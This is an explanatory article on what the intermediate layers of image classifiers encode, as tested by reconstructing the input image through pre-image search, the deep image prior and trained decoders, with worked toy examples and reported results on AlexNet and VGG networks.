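# What the intermediate layers of image classifiers encode, tested by reconstructing the input

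## What a layer keeps and what a reconstruction tests

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one score for each class on a fixed list, such as "red fox" or "saxophone". The network has anywhere from a handful of layers to more than a hundred between the pixels and the scores, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new set of numbers, its activations. Training adjusts the network's weights until the final scores agree with the labels on a large collection of pictures (usually ImageNet, with 1,000 classes). Nobody designs the middle layers' activations by hand; they are a by-product of this training. Reconstruction is one way to find out what a layer's activations contain. A researcher tries to reproduce the picture from that layer's activations alone.

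### From pixels to class scores

Most classifiers that researchers have studied this way are convolutional networks. According to the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), these networks dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020, after which transformers took over.

A convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. The layer slides each filter across the image and, at every position, multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant. Each filter produces a grid of responses called a channel, and the stack of channels is the layer's feature map. According to the Stanford course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, filters in the first layer come to respond to edges of some orientation or blotches of some colour, and filters in higher layers to larger patterns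 such as honeycombs or wheels. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet challenge in 2012, has 96 filters in its first layer, each 11 by 11 pixels, and moves them four pixels at a time. Its first feature map has 55 by 55 positions and 96 channels.

The other three operations are simpler. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces every negative number with zero. Max-pooling divides each channel into small blocks and keeps only the largest number in each, so pooling over two-by-two blocks discards three quarters of the activations. A fully connected layer computes each of its outputs as a weighted sum of all the activations from the previous layer. These outputs form a vector instead of a grid, and no entry corresponds to a particular place in the picture. The last fully connected layer produces the logits, the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities.

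The amount of data can grow before it shrinks as a picture passes through a network. In the Stanford notes' toy example, a picture of 32 by 32 pixels starts as 3,072 numbers (three colours per pixel). Twelve filters expand it to 12,288, ReLU doesn't change the count, pooling reduces it to 3,072, and the fully connected layer reduces it to 10 class scores.

### A worked example

For example, a filter with two weights might run over a grey image of four by four pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 9. It subtracts the brightness of each pixel's left-hand neighbour from the pixel's own, counting anything beyond the left edge as zero. The result is positive wherever the image brightens from left to right.

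```
image A      after filter      after ReLU     after pooling
2 2 7 3      2   0   5  -4     2 0 5 0        2 5
2 2 7 3      2   0   5  -4     2 0 5 0        4 0
0 4 4 1      0   4   0  -3     0 4 0 0
0 4 4 1      0   4   0  -3     0 4 0 0
```

The filter on its own loses nothing. Running totals along each row turn 2, 0, 5, −4 back into 2, 2, 7, 3. ReLU does lose something, namely how far the brightness fell at the right-hand edge, since −4 and −1 both become zero. Pooling then drops the position of each surviving number within its block, along with everything smaller than the maximum. Now a second image:

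```
image B      after filter      after ReLU     after pooling
1 1 6 6      1   0   5   0     1 0 5 0        2 5
2 0 0 5      2  -2   0   5     2 0 0 5        4 0
0 0 0 0      0   0   0   0     0 0 0 0
4 4 4 4      4   0   0   0     4 0 0 0
```

The two pictures look nothing alike, and the pooled output is the same.

The code of an image at a chosen layer, written Φ(x), is the full set of activations the layer produces for it. Here the code of image A after pooling is (2, 5, 4, 0). Any image with that code, or very nearly that code, is a pre-image of it, so A and B are both pre-images of (2, 5, 4, 0). An invariance is a change to the image that leaves its code unchanged. The code of image A stays the same if the right-hand column is darkened by any amount or the bright edge in the top two rows moves one pixel to the right, but it changes if that edge moves one pixel to the left, into the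 neighbouring block. Pooling therefore gives invariance only to some small shifts.

Sixteen pixels with ten grey levels each allow 10¹⁶ pictures, while four outputs between 0 and 9 allow at most 10,000 codes. Each code that occurs therefore has, on average, at least a trillion pre-images.

### How much survives, and at what depth

Naming one class out of 1,000 takes about ten bits. AlexNet's input holds 154,587 numbers, so a classifier could in principle discard nearly all the information in its input and still do its job. Whether it does has to be tested, because the sizes of the layers only partly answer the question. The example above has one filter, but real layers apply dozens or hundreds, and AlexNet's first feature map has 290,400 activations, more than the input. Later layers shrink to 4,096 and then 1,000 numbers. A continuous function from 154,587 numbers to 1,000 must give some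 different inputs the same output. But photographs make up only a tiny fraction of all possible pixel grids, so the layer sizes don't show how many photographs share an output.

According to one influential theory, the information bottleneck, training pushes a network to compress its input, keeping only the information needed to predict the label. Researchers tried to test this by estimating the mutual information between input and activations, which measures how much one reveals about the other but is hard to estimate in large networks. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, review a decade of such attempts. Some found a phase of compression during training, others found none with ReLU, and the outcome depended heavily on the estimator. Reconstruction avoids this estimate and tests how much of the input can be recovered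 from the activations.

Their own experiment does this one layer at a time. At each convolutional layer of nine ImageNet networks, they fitted a linear decoder to the layer's output at one position to recover the small patch of input that the filters cover there. The score is the share of the patch's variance that the decoder recovers. Among layers with filters wider than one pixel, the score started near 1.0 and, in seven of the nine networks, dropped to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the final layer. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose again at the end, from 0.49 to 0.79.

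Width predicted the score better than depth did. A more consistent predictor was the number of directions in which the patches actually vary, divided by the number of outputs the layer has for them. Layers with more outputs than directions of variation scored near 1.0 at any depth, so part of what looks like growing abstraction is a shortage of outputs. The scores are lower bounds on what a layer keeps, because larger decoders recovered more from the layers with a real bottleneck. Neighbouring windows often overlap, so a whole feature map may well preserve detail that the output at a single position does not. The experiment also does not directly measure how much of a whole picture survives, because losses at successive layers can add up.

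A failed reconstruction is generally harder to interpret than a successful one. Detail in a reconstructed picture must have come from somewhere, but detail can be missing either because the layer discarded it or because the method was too weak to extract it.

A successful reconstruction is also complicated to interpret, because some of its detail may come from outside the code. About a trillion grids fit the toy code (2, 5, 4, 0), and most of them look like noise. Choosing among them requires an image prior, which is knowledge, absent from the code, of what natural images look like. The prior can be a formula, such as a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. It can also be in the weights of a decoder, a second network trained on many pictures to turn codes into images. Sharp fur on a reconstructed fox may therefore come from the code or from the decoder's training on pictures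 of foxes.

### Closeness in pixels and closeness in code

One can compare a reconstruction with the original image pixel by pixel, or feed it back through the classifier and compare its code with the original code. A common measure for the second comparison is the relative squared error ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖² / ‖Φ(x)‖², where x is the original, x′ is the reconstruction, and Φ(x) is the code of x. An error of zero means that x′ is an exact pre-image of Φ(x).

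The standard pixel measure is PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixels, and compares it with the largest value a pixel can take:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

The score is in decibels, and a higher score means a closer reconstruction. A score 10 decibels higher means a tenth of the squared error. Compressed photographs typically score between 30 and 50. With MAX = 9, three candidate reconstructions of image A score as follows.

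| Candidate | PSNR | Its code | Error in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image B | 10.1 dB | (2, 5, 4, 0) | 0% |
| Pixel-by-pixel average of A and B | 16.1 dB | (2, 5, 2, 0) | 9% |
| Image A with four pixels changed by one grey level | 25.1 dB | (3, 7, 5, 0) | 13% |

The two rankings are exactly opposite. The middle row matters most in practice because a decoder trained to minimise squared pixel error moves towards averages of pre-images. Such an average keeps the expected pixel error low, but it need not be a pre-image itself.

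The right score depends on the question. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) argue in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* that comparing codes is the natural way to study invariances, because the interesting result is an image that differs from the original but has the same code. Testing whether a layer still determines the colour of a bird's wing requires comparing the reconstruction with the original image.

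Neither the distance between codes nor the pixel error is easy to interpret by itself. A code can be far from the true one and still lead back to the right picture. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added random noise to the codes of 64 ImageNet pictures and then searched for images matching the noisy codes. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, a deep convolutional classifier, they recovered the pictures almost perfectly even when the noisy code was at a correlation distance of 0.7 from the true one (0 means perfectly correlated, 1 uncorrelated). Pixel error can also mislead. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) reconstructed pictures from the late stages of a transformer that detects objects. The average squared error was higher than for a structureless grey image, the mean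 of the whole dataset, yet the reconstructions showed recognisable, object-specific content.

Blur is the best-known weakness of pixel measures, because it changes how a picture looks much more than it changes the squared error. This is one reason Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, proposed the distance now known as LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). *CLPIPS* (2026), a paper on adapting the measure to individual users, describes how it is computed. Both images are run through a pretrained network such as AlexNet or VGG, the activations of several convolutional layers are normalised channel by channel, and a weighted distance is taken between them. A lower distance means the images are more similar. To test such distances, Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements. For each one, a person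 saw a small patch and two distorted versions, and picked the version closer to the original. Distances between deep features agreed with people far better than PSNR did, but features from untrained networks did much worse than those from trained ones.

LPIPS measures the distance between two images' codes in an ImageNet network, and *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on evaluating synthetic radiology images, points out that it inherits that network's bias. This matters particularly for inversion. If the network is a classifier much like the one under study, the two may share invariances, and LPIPS would then miss the details that the studied layer has lost. Reporting PSNR as well gives some protection, and Onoo and colleagues found the same broad trends with both.

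### Adversarial examples

In the last row of the table, a tiny change in the pixels moves the code more than a large one does. Something similar happens in real classifiers with adversarial examples, which are images altered by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation so that the classifier names the wrong class. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2014 that a perturbation too faint for people to notice can make a convolutional network assign an image to any chosen class. This is compatible with the noise experiment of Onoo and colleagues, despite the apparent tension, because they added random noise to the code, whereas an adversary changes the pixels in the direction to which the network is most sensitive.

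The usual defense against adversarial examples is adversarial training. Engineers repeatedly generate adversarial examples against the current network and train it to label them correctly, so that small perturbations change its output less. Two questions for reconstruction are whether the codes of a clean picture and its adversarially altered copy already differ in early layers or only near the logits, and whether an adversarially trained network has invariances closer to those of people.

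### Origins

Before deep learning, researchers in the 1980s inverted small networks by adjusting an input until the output matched a target. Interest then moved to hand-designed descriptors, chiefly SIFT (1999) and HOG (2005), which summarise a picture by counting edge directions within small regions. In an example from Li and colleagues, a typical HOG turns a picture of 320 by 240 pixels into 40 by 30 cells with nine direction counts each, or 10,800 numbers. Weinzaepfel and colleagues rebuilt photographs from SIFT descriptors by pasting together patches from a large stock, and in 2013 Vondrick and colleagues trained a model to rebuild them from HOG. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) dates the first attempts to visualise convolutional networks to 2013 as well, including DeconvNet, which projects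 chosen activations back to the pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi first inverted whole codes from deep classifiers in 2014 by searching for a matching image, and in 2015 Dosovitskiy and Brox used decoders that predict the image directly.

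## Searching for an image that matches the code

The oldest way to invert whole codes from a deep classifier is to adjust an image's pixels until the classifier produces nearly the same code as it did for the original picture. Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2015), start from random noise and keep the classifier's weights fixed. Their method needs no second network or training pictures.

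### The search, step by step

The program feeds the noise image to the classifier and compares the resulting code with the target code. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, then computes a gradient, which is how much the mismatch would grow if each pixel became slightly brighter. The program changes each pixel's brightness slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch and repeats the cycle a few hundred times.

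The toy network with one filter, ReLU and pooling is small enough to follow by hand. The target is (2, 5, 4, 0), the code of image A, and each step changes a pixel by a quarter of its gradient.

```
start             after one step       after two steps
3 1 4 6           2.5  0  5  6         2.25  0  5  6
0 2 2 1           0    2  2  1         0     2  2  1
5 5 1 3           4.5  5  1  3         4.25  5  2  2
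2 0 6 4           2    3  3  4         2     3  3  4

code:
(3, 3, 5, 6)      (2.5, 5, 4.5, 2)     (2.25, 5, 4.25, 1)
error in code:
93%               10%                  2.5%
```

After two steps, the code is close to the target, but the image looks like neither A nor B. Half of its pixels still have their starting values, because a pixel that contributes to none of the four responses that remain after pooling has a gradient of zero, so the search never changes it. In a real network, too, many inputs match a given code. Shu (2026) points out in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* that the starting image, the regulariser and the path of the search determine which one the search returns.

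### The objective

A regulariser is a term that penalises images for looking unnatural, and it is how this method supplies an image prior. In their extended paper of 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi look for the image x that minimises

R_range(x) + R_TV(x) + C · E[ ‖Φ(shift(x)) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² ]

where Φ₀ is the target code and E is an average over small random shifts of the image. The fraction is the relative squared error in code, which would be 1 for a code of all zeros.

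R_range keeps pixel brightness within the limits of a photograph. The program divides each pixel's magnitude (measured from the average image) by a typical value of 80 and raises the result to the sixth power, so a pixel at twice the typical value is penalized 64 times as much as one at the typical value. It also caps magnitudes at 160. With this cap alone, pixel values tended to move to the extremes.

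R_TV is the total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. At each pixel it adds the squared differences from the neighbours to the right and below, then raises the sum to the power β/2. If the brightness rises by 10 along a row, the penalty with β = 1 is 10 whether the rise happens in one jump or in ten steps of 1. With β = 2, the penalty is 100 for the single jump and 10 for the gradual rise. Image processing usually uses β = 1, but this produced isolated bright spikes at the positions where the network samples the picture. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore chose β = 2, which removes the spikes but makes edges blurrier.

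The idea of random shifts, or jitter, comes from Google's "inceptionism" images of 2015. Early layers sample the picture at widely spaced positions. Shifting the image by a few pixels before each step spreads the gradient over the pixels in between, which generally makes the reconstructions crisper. The maximum shift is about a quarter of the layer's stride, the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in its feature map.

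The constant C sets the weight of matching the code relative to smoothness. Mahendran and Vedaldi scaled all the terms to be near 1 for a reasonable reconstruction, so C = 300 emphasizes matching the code and C = 1 balances the two roughly evenly. For AlexNet they used 300 up to the third convolutional layer, 100 for the fourth, 20 for the fifth, and 1 for all later layers.

A run takes 300 steps with jitter and 50 finer steps without it. On an ordinary processor of the time, a run took a few seconds for early layers and a few minutes for late ones.

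The method has changed little since. *Hypersolid* (2026), a paper on visual representations, inspects them by searching for an image that matches a given code, using a total-variation penalty and random shifts of up to 32 pixels. Its main addition is to start with an image of 28 by 28 pixels and enlarge it in stages to 224 by 224.

### Results on AlexNet and the VGG networks

The original experiments are old, and so are the networks they used: AlexNet, the similar but denser VGG-M, and VGG-16, which has many more layers with small filters. The experiments include measurements only for AlexNet, so the results for the two VGG networks can be compared only by looking at pictures.

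In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of AlexNet for 100 ImageNet validation images that were not used to train the network. They used three strengths of smoothing, each ten times the one before. The table gives the distance between the reconstruction's code and the target, as a percentage of the average distance between the codes of two different test images.

| Layer of AlexNet | Weak smoothing | Medium | Strong |
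|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 10.0 | 20.2 | 40.8 |
| Third convolutional | 14.5 | 14.4 | 25.6 |
| Fifth convolutional | 12.6 | 15.4 | 25.7 |
| First fully connected | 12.4 | 14.2 | 18.6 |
| Second fully connected | 12.8 | 15.4 | 17.1 |
| Logits | 5.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 |

The logits were the easiest code to match, although their reconstructions resembled the originals least. They contain only 1,000 numbers, compared with 290,400 in the first feature map. A low code error therefore shows that the search worked, but it doesn't measure how much detail the layer kept. Strong smoothing quadruples the error in the first layer because it removes the fine detail that layer's code depends on. It increases the error much less in the late layers.

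The 2016 paper uses the relative squared error instead. With a suitable C, Mahendran and Vedaldi kept it between 10 and 20% even in the deepest layers. This was surprisingly low, since the same search left an error of 37% on HOG, the much simpler hand-designed descriptor, and the trained model of Vondrick and colleagues left 60%. But because the error is squared, 10 to 20% means that the distance between the reconstruction's code and the target code is still 32 to 45% of the target code's length.

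To judge whether this was close enough, Mahendran and Vedaldi checked whether AlexNet gave the reconstruction the same class as the original. With the right C, it did so more than 80% of the time in most cases. The test rules out gross failures but is lenient, because an image can lose nearly all its detail and still belong to the same class.

They also tested whether the smoothing helps people understand the images. Thirteen people, all new to this line of research, saw pairs of reconstructions of the same picture from the same layer and chose the one "whose content is more easily understood". The reconstructions came from 25 pictures and four layers of AlexNet, with no regularisation, weak regularisation (C = 100) or strong regularisation (C = 1). Some regularisation always did better than none, and for very deep layers people clearly preferred strong regularisation. However, people judged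 only how easy the reconstructions were to understand, and an easily understood reconstruction can still misrepresent the original picture.

### From early layers to late ones

The reconstructions of a photograph of a red fox change gradually with depth. Those from the first few layers of all three networks are very close to the original photograph. Those from the later convolutional layers are increasingly fuzzy but still preserve details of this particular fox. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers contain parts that are similar but not identical to those in the photograph, and arranged differently. Even the logits seem to preserve some details of the individual picture.

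VGG-M's reconstructions are sharper than AlexNet's. In VGG-16 the change is more gradual, and the fox's nose and eyes remain clearer in the last convolutional layers, even though those layers come after many more processing steps. Depth alone is therefore a poor guide to how much information a layer has lost. Spiridonov and colleagues similarly found that a layer's width predicts recoverability better than its position.

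Two further experiments inverted only part of a code. When Mahendran and Vedaldi used only the central five by five positions of a feature map, the reconstructed region was in some cases clearly smaller than the area of the picture that can in principle affect those positions. In a version of AlexNet, the early filters form two separate groups, and the second experiment inverted each group's output separately. Reconstructions from one group recovered mostly colour, and those from the other recovered mostly sharp edges and brightness. This specialisation emerged in training rather than by design.

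The layers did not all get the same smoothing, which weakens the comparison between them. C was 300 for the early layers and 1 for the fully connected ones, so some of the growing fuzziness comes from the method. But when Mahendran and Vedaldi reduced the smoothing for AlexNet's last layers, the detail didn't come back. The codes still matched very accurately, but the images filled with high-frequency noise and barely resembled anything natural. The late codes may contain no more detail, or total variation may be too weak a prior to recover it.

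Reconstructions can also contain content that comes from the classifier's weights rather than the original picture. Many reconstructions from deep layers have large green areas. The prior treats all colours alike, and the green persisted when Mahendran and Vedaldi gradually removed the prior, when they tried ten more pictures with no green in them, and when they switched to a network trained on scenes, so it evidently comes from the networks. In a related experiment, they dropped the target code and searched for an image that maximises a single class score, such as the one for "tree frog". The result contained recognisable parts of the animal. Frog parts in an inversion of the logits therefore show only that the code identifies a frog. To show that a late layer keeps details of one picture, a reconstruction must contain something that distinguishes that picture from others of the same class.

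### What different restarts reveal

Starting from different noise produces a somewhat different reconstruction. If all the reconstructions match the code equally well, the code does not determine the features that differ between them, and the layer is invariant to those differences.

In VGG-16, invariance grows with depth, from small changes of pose to large rearrangements. Four reconstructions of a spoonbill from a late convolutional layer differ slightly in body pose, visible in the legs. Reconstructions of an abstract painting keep its texture but differ in the positions of the corners, the number and direction of the edges, and the colours of individual patches. At the second fully connected layer, reconstructions of the spoonbill and a monkey show several copies of the animal or its parts, at different places and sizes. The monkey's eye is about 20% larger than in the original, and the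 patches of the painting are about 70% larger.

This reading depends on the searches having succeeded. If a search gets stuck at a poor match, its result can differ from another's for reasons unrelated to invariance. To check, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran 24 restarts for each of 24 pictures on AlexNet. For every value of C except 1, the error in code varied very little between restarts, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less. But they used C = 1 for the fully connected layers, where the rearrangements are most dramatic, and relied there on the class staying the same. The small changes of pose in the convolutional layers are therefore better supported as invariances than the scattered copies in the fully connected layers.

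A few restarts also can't show the full extent of an invariance. They all start from similar noise and use the same prior, so they reach only some of the pre-images.

### How much depends on the prior

Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, varied the prior while keeping the rest of the search the same. They matched codes from the layer before the logits for 100 pictures per network and counted how many reconstructions were closer to the original picture than to the starting noise, using LPIPS in place of human judges. For a normally trained ResNet50, a 50-layer ImageNet classifier, the share was 0% with no regulariser and 16% with a mixture of smoothing penalties and small random transformations. For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10's small pictures, the same change raised the share from 0% to 21%. The nonzero figures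 are rough because they varied widely with the network used to compute LPIPS. Changing the starting noise hardly affected the results.

Researchers also tried a regulariser that rewards distance from the original image. For almost every network tested, including adversarially trained ones, the search then found matching images that looked nothing like the original. This regulariser biases the search against images that resemble the original, just as smoothing biases it towards them.

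Nanda and colleagues conclude that networks should be compared without a regulariser. Feather and colleagues also use none when they make model metamers, the matched images they show to people. Mahendran and Vedaldi had argued for using one, because nobody trains a classifier on unnatural images and its behaviour on them is of little interest. Searching without a regulariser tests how far the code alone determines what an image looks like, while adding one restricts the test to natural-looking images that share the code. Total variation is poorly suited to the second purpose, because many smooth images show nothing recognisable. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) reports that reconstructions from AlexNet's late, fully connected layers with this kind of regulariser do not look much like natural images.

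### The deep image prior

A stronger prior usually has to be learned from pictures, and it can then insert what it has learned. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, found a way around this. They generate the image with a second convolutional network that has never been trained. Its input is a fixed block of random noise, z, and its output is the image f(z). The search adjusts this network's roughly two million weights, θ, instead of the pixels:

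minimise over θ: ‖Φ(f_θ(z)) − Φ₀‖²

The weights start at random for every new picture, and the only data involved is the one target code.

This method favours natural images even though a network of that size can produce almost any image, including noise. Ulyanov and colleagues tested this by fitting the network directly to four targets: a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The error fell much faster for the photograph and its noisy copy than for the shuffled pixels and pure noise. Convolutional filters apply the same weights everywhere in the image, so the network can produce repeated structure more easily than unrelated pixel values. Gradient descent passes through natural-looking images on its way to noisy ones, so the prior works only if the search stops before it reaches the noisy ones. In one example with a heavily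 compressed picture, the output had no compression artefacts after 2,400 steps but had them again after 50,000.

The researchers then inverted AlexNet from its first convolutional layer to its logits with three priors: total variation, the untrained network, and a decoder trained on pictures. At the first two fully connected layers, total variation gave noisy images, the untrained network gave images that were often still interpretable, and the trained decoder tended to give blurry averages. The comparison is by eye, but it helps answer the question Mahendran and Vedaldi had left open. The noise in their reconstructions from late layers came at least partly from the prior, and the fully connected layers contain more information than those images showed. The untrained network contains no information about animals or objects, so anything recognisable must come from the code or from the classifier's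 weights.

The deep image prior has its own biases. *Deep Spectral Prior* (2025) describes how this prior fits smooth, low-frequency content first, and fits texture and fine edges either too late or together with the noise. It is therefore better suited to showing which objects a code contains and where they are than to showing the exact texture of their surfaces.

### Inverting a damaged code

Onoo and colleagues used the deep image prior for their noise experiment, with 10,000 steps per search. To place each noisy code at a chosen correlation distance c from the true one, they added Gaussian noise with a variance of

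σ² = Var(h) · (1 / (1 − c)² − 1)

where Var(h) is the variance of the activations in the true code. At c = 0.7 the noise has about ten times the variance of the code itself. The near-perfect recovery of pictures from such codes in VGG19's lower and middle layers is therefore a striking result.

The search can recover an image even after random noise is added to its code, because the codes of real images occupy only a tiny part of the space of activations. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, VGG19's first layer turns 150,528 input numbers into about 3.2 million activations. These activations depend heavily on one another, and the noise breaks those dependencies in a way that no image could. The search therefore can't match the noisy code exactly, and it finds the image whose code is nearest, which is usually the original. Onoo and colleagues illustrate this with a model of 100 artificial neurons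 that all respond to a single number between 0 and 1. Even after a large disturbance to the 100 responses, the closest undisturbed pattern is often the one produced by the original number.

They summarise the effect in a measure called representation size. This is how far a code can be from the true code, in correlation distance, while the pixels of the reconstruction stay within a correlation distance of 0.1 of the original picture's. The sizes below are averages for the first layer in each of VGG19's five blocks; the numbers of activations follow from the network's design.

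| Code | Numbers in the code | Representation size |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, with no classifier | 150,528 | 0.32 |
| Block 1 | 3,211,264 | 0.81 |
| Block 2 | 1,605,632 | 0.78 |
| Block 3 | 802,816 | 0.73 |
| Block 4 | 401,408 | 0.40 |
| Block 5 | 100,352 | 0.11 |

The top row is a control. The deep image prior removes noise by itself, so some of the recovery might not come from the classifier. To measure this, Onoo and colleagues added noise to the pictures themselves and fitted the untrained network directly to the noisy pictures. The size of 0.32 is far below those of the first three blocks, so the prior can't account for them. In a second check, they optimised the pixels directly, without the deep image prior, for all 64 pictures and all 16 convolutional layers of VGG19, and report that the findings hold.

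Onoo and colleagues tested several networks that aren't classifiers, including the vision transformers CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels. Recovery from noisy codes also worked in the lower and middle layers of DINOv2 and in the lower layers of CLIP, though the searches on CLIP were unstable and often ended in a single-colour image. Such a failure is weak evidence about CLIP, since the search may not have found the picture.

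Onoo and colleagues suggest that representation size could also help diagnose how a network handles individual pictures. They compared eight pictures that VGG19 classified correctly with eight for which the right label was not among its top five predictions. The correctly classified pictures had larger representation sizes, especially in the later layers. With so few pictures, this is only a first indication. The misclassified pictures may also differ in other ways, such as clutter, that make them harder to reconstruct.

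Four images of pure noise had a size of zero in every layer. The paper connects this to what the network has learned. A simpler explanation is that the deep image prior strongly resists producing noise, so the search may be unable to rebuild a noise image even from a perfect code. Repeating this comparison with direct pixel optimisation would help separate the two explanations.

### Whether detail and abstraction coexist

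Onoo and colleagues claim more broadly that a network can form abstract features without discarding the fine detail of its input. Their measurements support this for early and middle layers. By the third block, VGG19 has combined its input through several layers of filters, and the picture can still be recovered from a badly damaged code. In the fourth block, the average size is 0.40, only a little above that of raw pixels, and the size varies a great deal between pictures (the standard deviation is 0.30). In the fifth, the average is 0.11, well below that of raw pixels, with a standard deviation of 0.17, so many pictures must have scored close to zero. The experiment doesn't include the fully connected layers, where a classifier is at its most abstract.

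A layer can have a small representation size and still keep the picture's detail, because the measure depends on both how much detail the code contains and how redundantly it stores that detail. The fifth block has little room for redundancy, since it has fewer activations than the picture has input numbers. Even if a code contained every detail exactly once, moderate noise would ruin the reconstruction. For the late layers, the more relevant evidence is therefore the work of Mahendran and Vedaldi and of Ulyanov and colleagues, who inverted undamaged codes and found that some detail survives but much is lost.

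Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, studied what layers encode by comparing the codes of different pictures instead of reconstructing the input. They sorted ImageNet pictures into groups by edge density, colour warmth and texture roughness. For each picture, they found the ten nearest neighbours in a given layer's code and counted how many belonged to the same group. About 15% would match by chance. In early layers, the figure was above 48% for all four models they tested. In late layers, it fell considerably for the two trained as classifiers, a transformer and a convolutional network called ConvNeXt, but stayed high for DINOv2 and for iGPT, which learned to predict the next pixel.

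The type of network can't fully explain the difference, because one of the classifiers is a transformer, like DINOv2 and iGPT. The training goal is a likely cause, since colour or texture that doesn't help to name the class is of no use to a classifier. But the models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training goal. Detail and abstraction seem able to coexist even in late layers, since DINOv2's late codes grouped dogs together while remaining sensitive to low-level features. They coexist to a much lesser degree in the late layers of classifiers.

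An image's nearest neighbours depend mostly on whatever dominates its code. A code with thousands of numbers can store the background colour in a few of them without changing which images are closest. A search for a matching image or a trained decoder might still recover that colour, though studies with decoders disagree about how much colour and position the late layers of classifiers keep.

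## Decoders trained to predict the input

A decoder is trained beforehand on many pictures and can then turn any code from its layer into an image in one pass, whereas a search has to start afresh for every picture. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Convolutional Networks with Convolutional Networks*, trained such decoders for every layer of AlexNet. A reconstruction took about 5 milliseconds, compared with the 6 seconds that Mahendran and Vedaldi reported for a search.

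Training requires only pairs of codes and images. The classifier, whose weights stay fixed, turns each training image x into a code Φ(x), and the decoder f predicts the image from that code. Training adjusts the decoder's weights to reduce the squared difference between the pixels of f(Φ(x)) and those of x. This doesn't require a gradient from the classifier, so the method also works on descriptors that have none.

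### The expected pre-image

A decoder gives one answer per code, however many pictures share that code. Take a single code φ, and let m be the average of all natural images that have it, weighted by how often each occurs. If the decoder answers with some image c, its expected squared error is

E[ ‖x − c‖² | φ ] = E[ ‖x − m‖² | φ ] + ‖m − c‖²

There is no cross term because the differences x − m average to zero. The decoder controls only ‖m − c‖², which is zero when c = m. The best answer is therefore m, which Dosovitskiy and Brox call the expected pre-image in the published version of *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2016).

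The error that remains, E[ ‖x − m‖² | φ ], is the variance among the pictures that share the code, and no decoder can reduce it. If half of these pictures show a bird facing left and half show it facing right, the best output is a faint bird facing both ways. An edge that could lie anywhere within ten pixels becomes a gradual transition ten pixels wide, while anything the pictures have in common stays sharp. Blur in a region therefore shows that the code does not determine the details there, but only if the decoder is close to the best possible one, since a decoder that is too small or badly trained also produces blur.

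### A two-pixel example

Suppose images have two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and the code is their sum. In natural images the pixel values are nearly equal, as in (0.52, 0.48), which has code 1.

A search that starts at (1.0, 0.2) darkens both pixels equally, because they have the same gradient, and stops at (0.9, 0.1), where the code is 1. A decoder trained on natural images returns (0.5, 0.5), the average of the natural images whose pixels add up to 1. Both answers match the code exactly, but the squared pixel error is 0.29 for the search and 0.0008 for the decoder.

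The code determines only the sum of the two pixels. The decoder gets both nearly right because it has also learned that the two pixels are nearly equal in natural images. The code therefore identifies the image only among natural images. If the original were an unnatural image, (0.9, 0.1), the decoder would still output (0.5, 0.5), which is badly wrong. A decoder trained on images whose second pixel is always black would output (1, 0) for the same code.

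A total variation penalty would fix the search in this example, because it favours images whose neighbouring pixels have equal values. But photographs have many regularities that a smoothness penalty can't capture, such as grass usually being green.

### AlexNet layer by layer

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each of AlexNet's eight layers on the ImageNet training images. The decoders for convolutional layers start from the feature map and repeatedly double its width and height. A fully connected layer's output has no grid, so its decoder first uses three fully connected layers to build a 4 × 4 grid, then enlarges it to 128 × 128 pixels.

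On 1,024 validation pictures, reconstructions from convolutional layers looked very similar to the originals, though fine detail faded in deeper layers. Quality dropped visibly between the last convolutional layer, CONV5, and the first fully connected layer, FC6. Reconstructions from FC6, FC7 and the logits (FC8) were blurry, but they had the right colours and roughly the right layout.

*Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, a follow-up by the same two researchers, reports the errors of these decoders and of Mahendran and Vedaldi's search. Each error is the distance between the reconstruction and the original, measured in pixels or in code, as a percentage of the average distance between two different test pictures.

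| Layer of AlexNet | Decoder, error in pixels | Search, error in pixels | Search, error in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONV5 (after pooling) | 35 | 71 | 19 |
| FC6 | 51 | 80 | 19 |
| FC7 | 56 | 82 | 16 |
| FC8 (logits) | 58 | 84 | 9 |

A decoder that ignored the code and always returned the average of all pictures would have an error of about 71%, because two random pictures are roughly √2 times as far from each other as each is from the average. The decoder for the logits does only slightly better. Measured by squared error, it accounts for roughly a third of the variation between pictures, while the decoder for CONV5 accounts for roughly three quarters. The search does worse than the average picture at all three fully connected layers.

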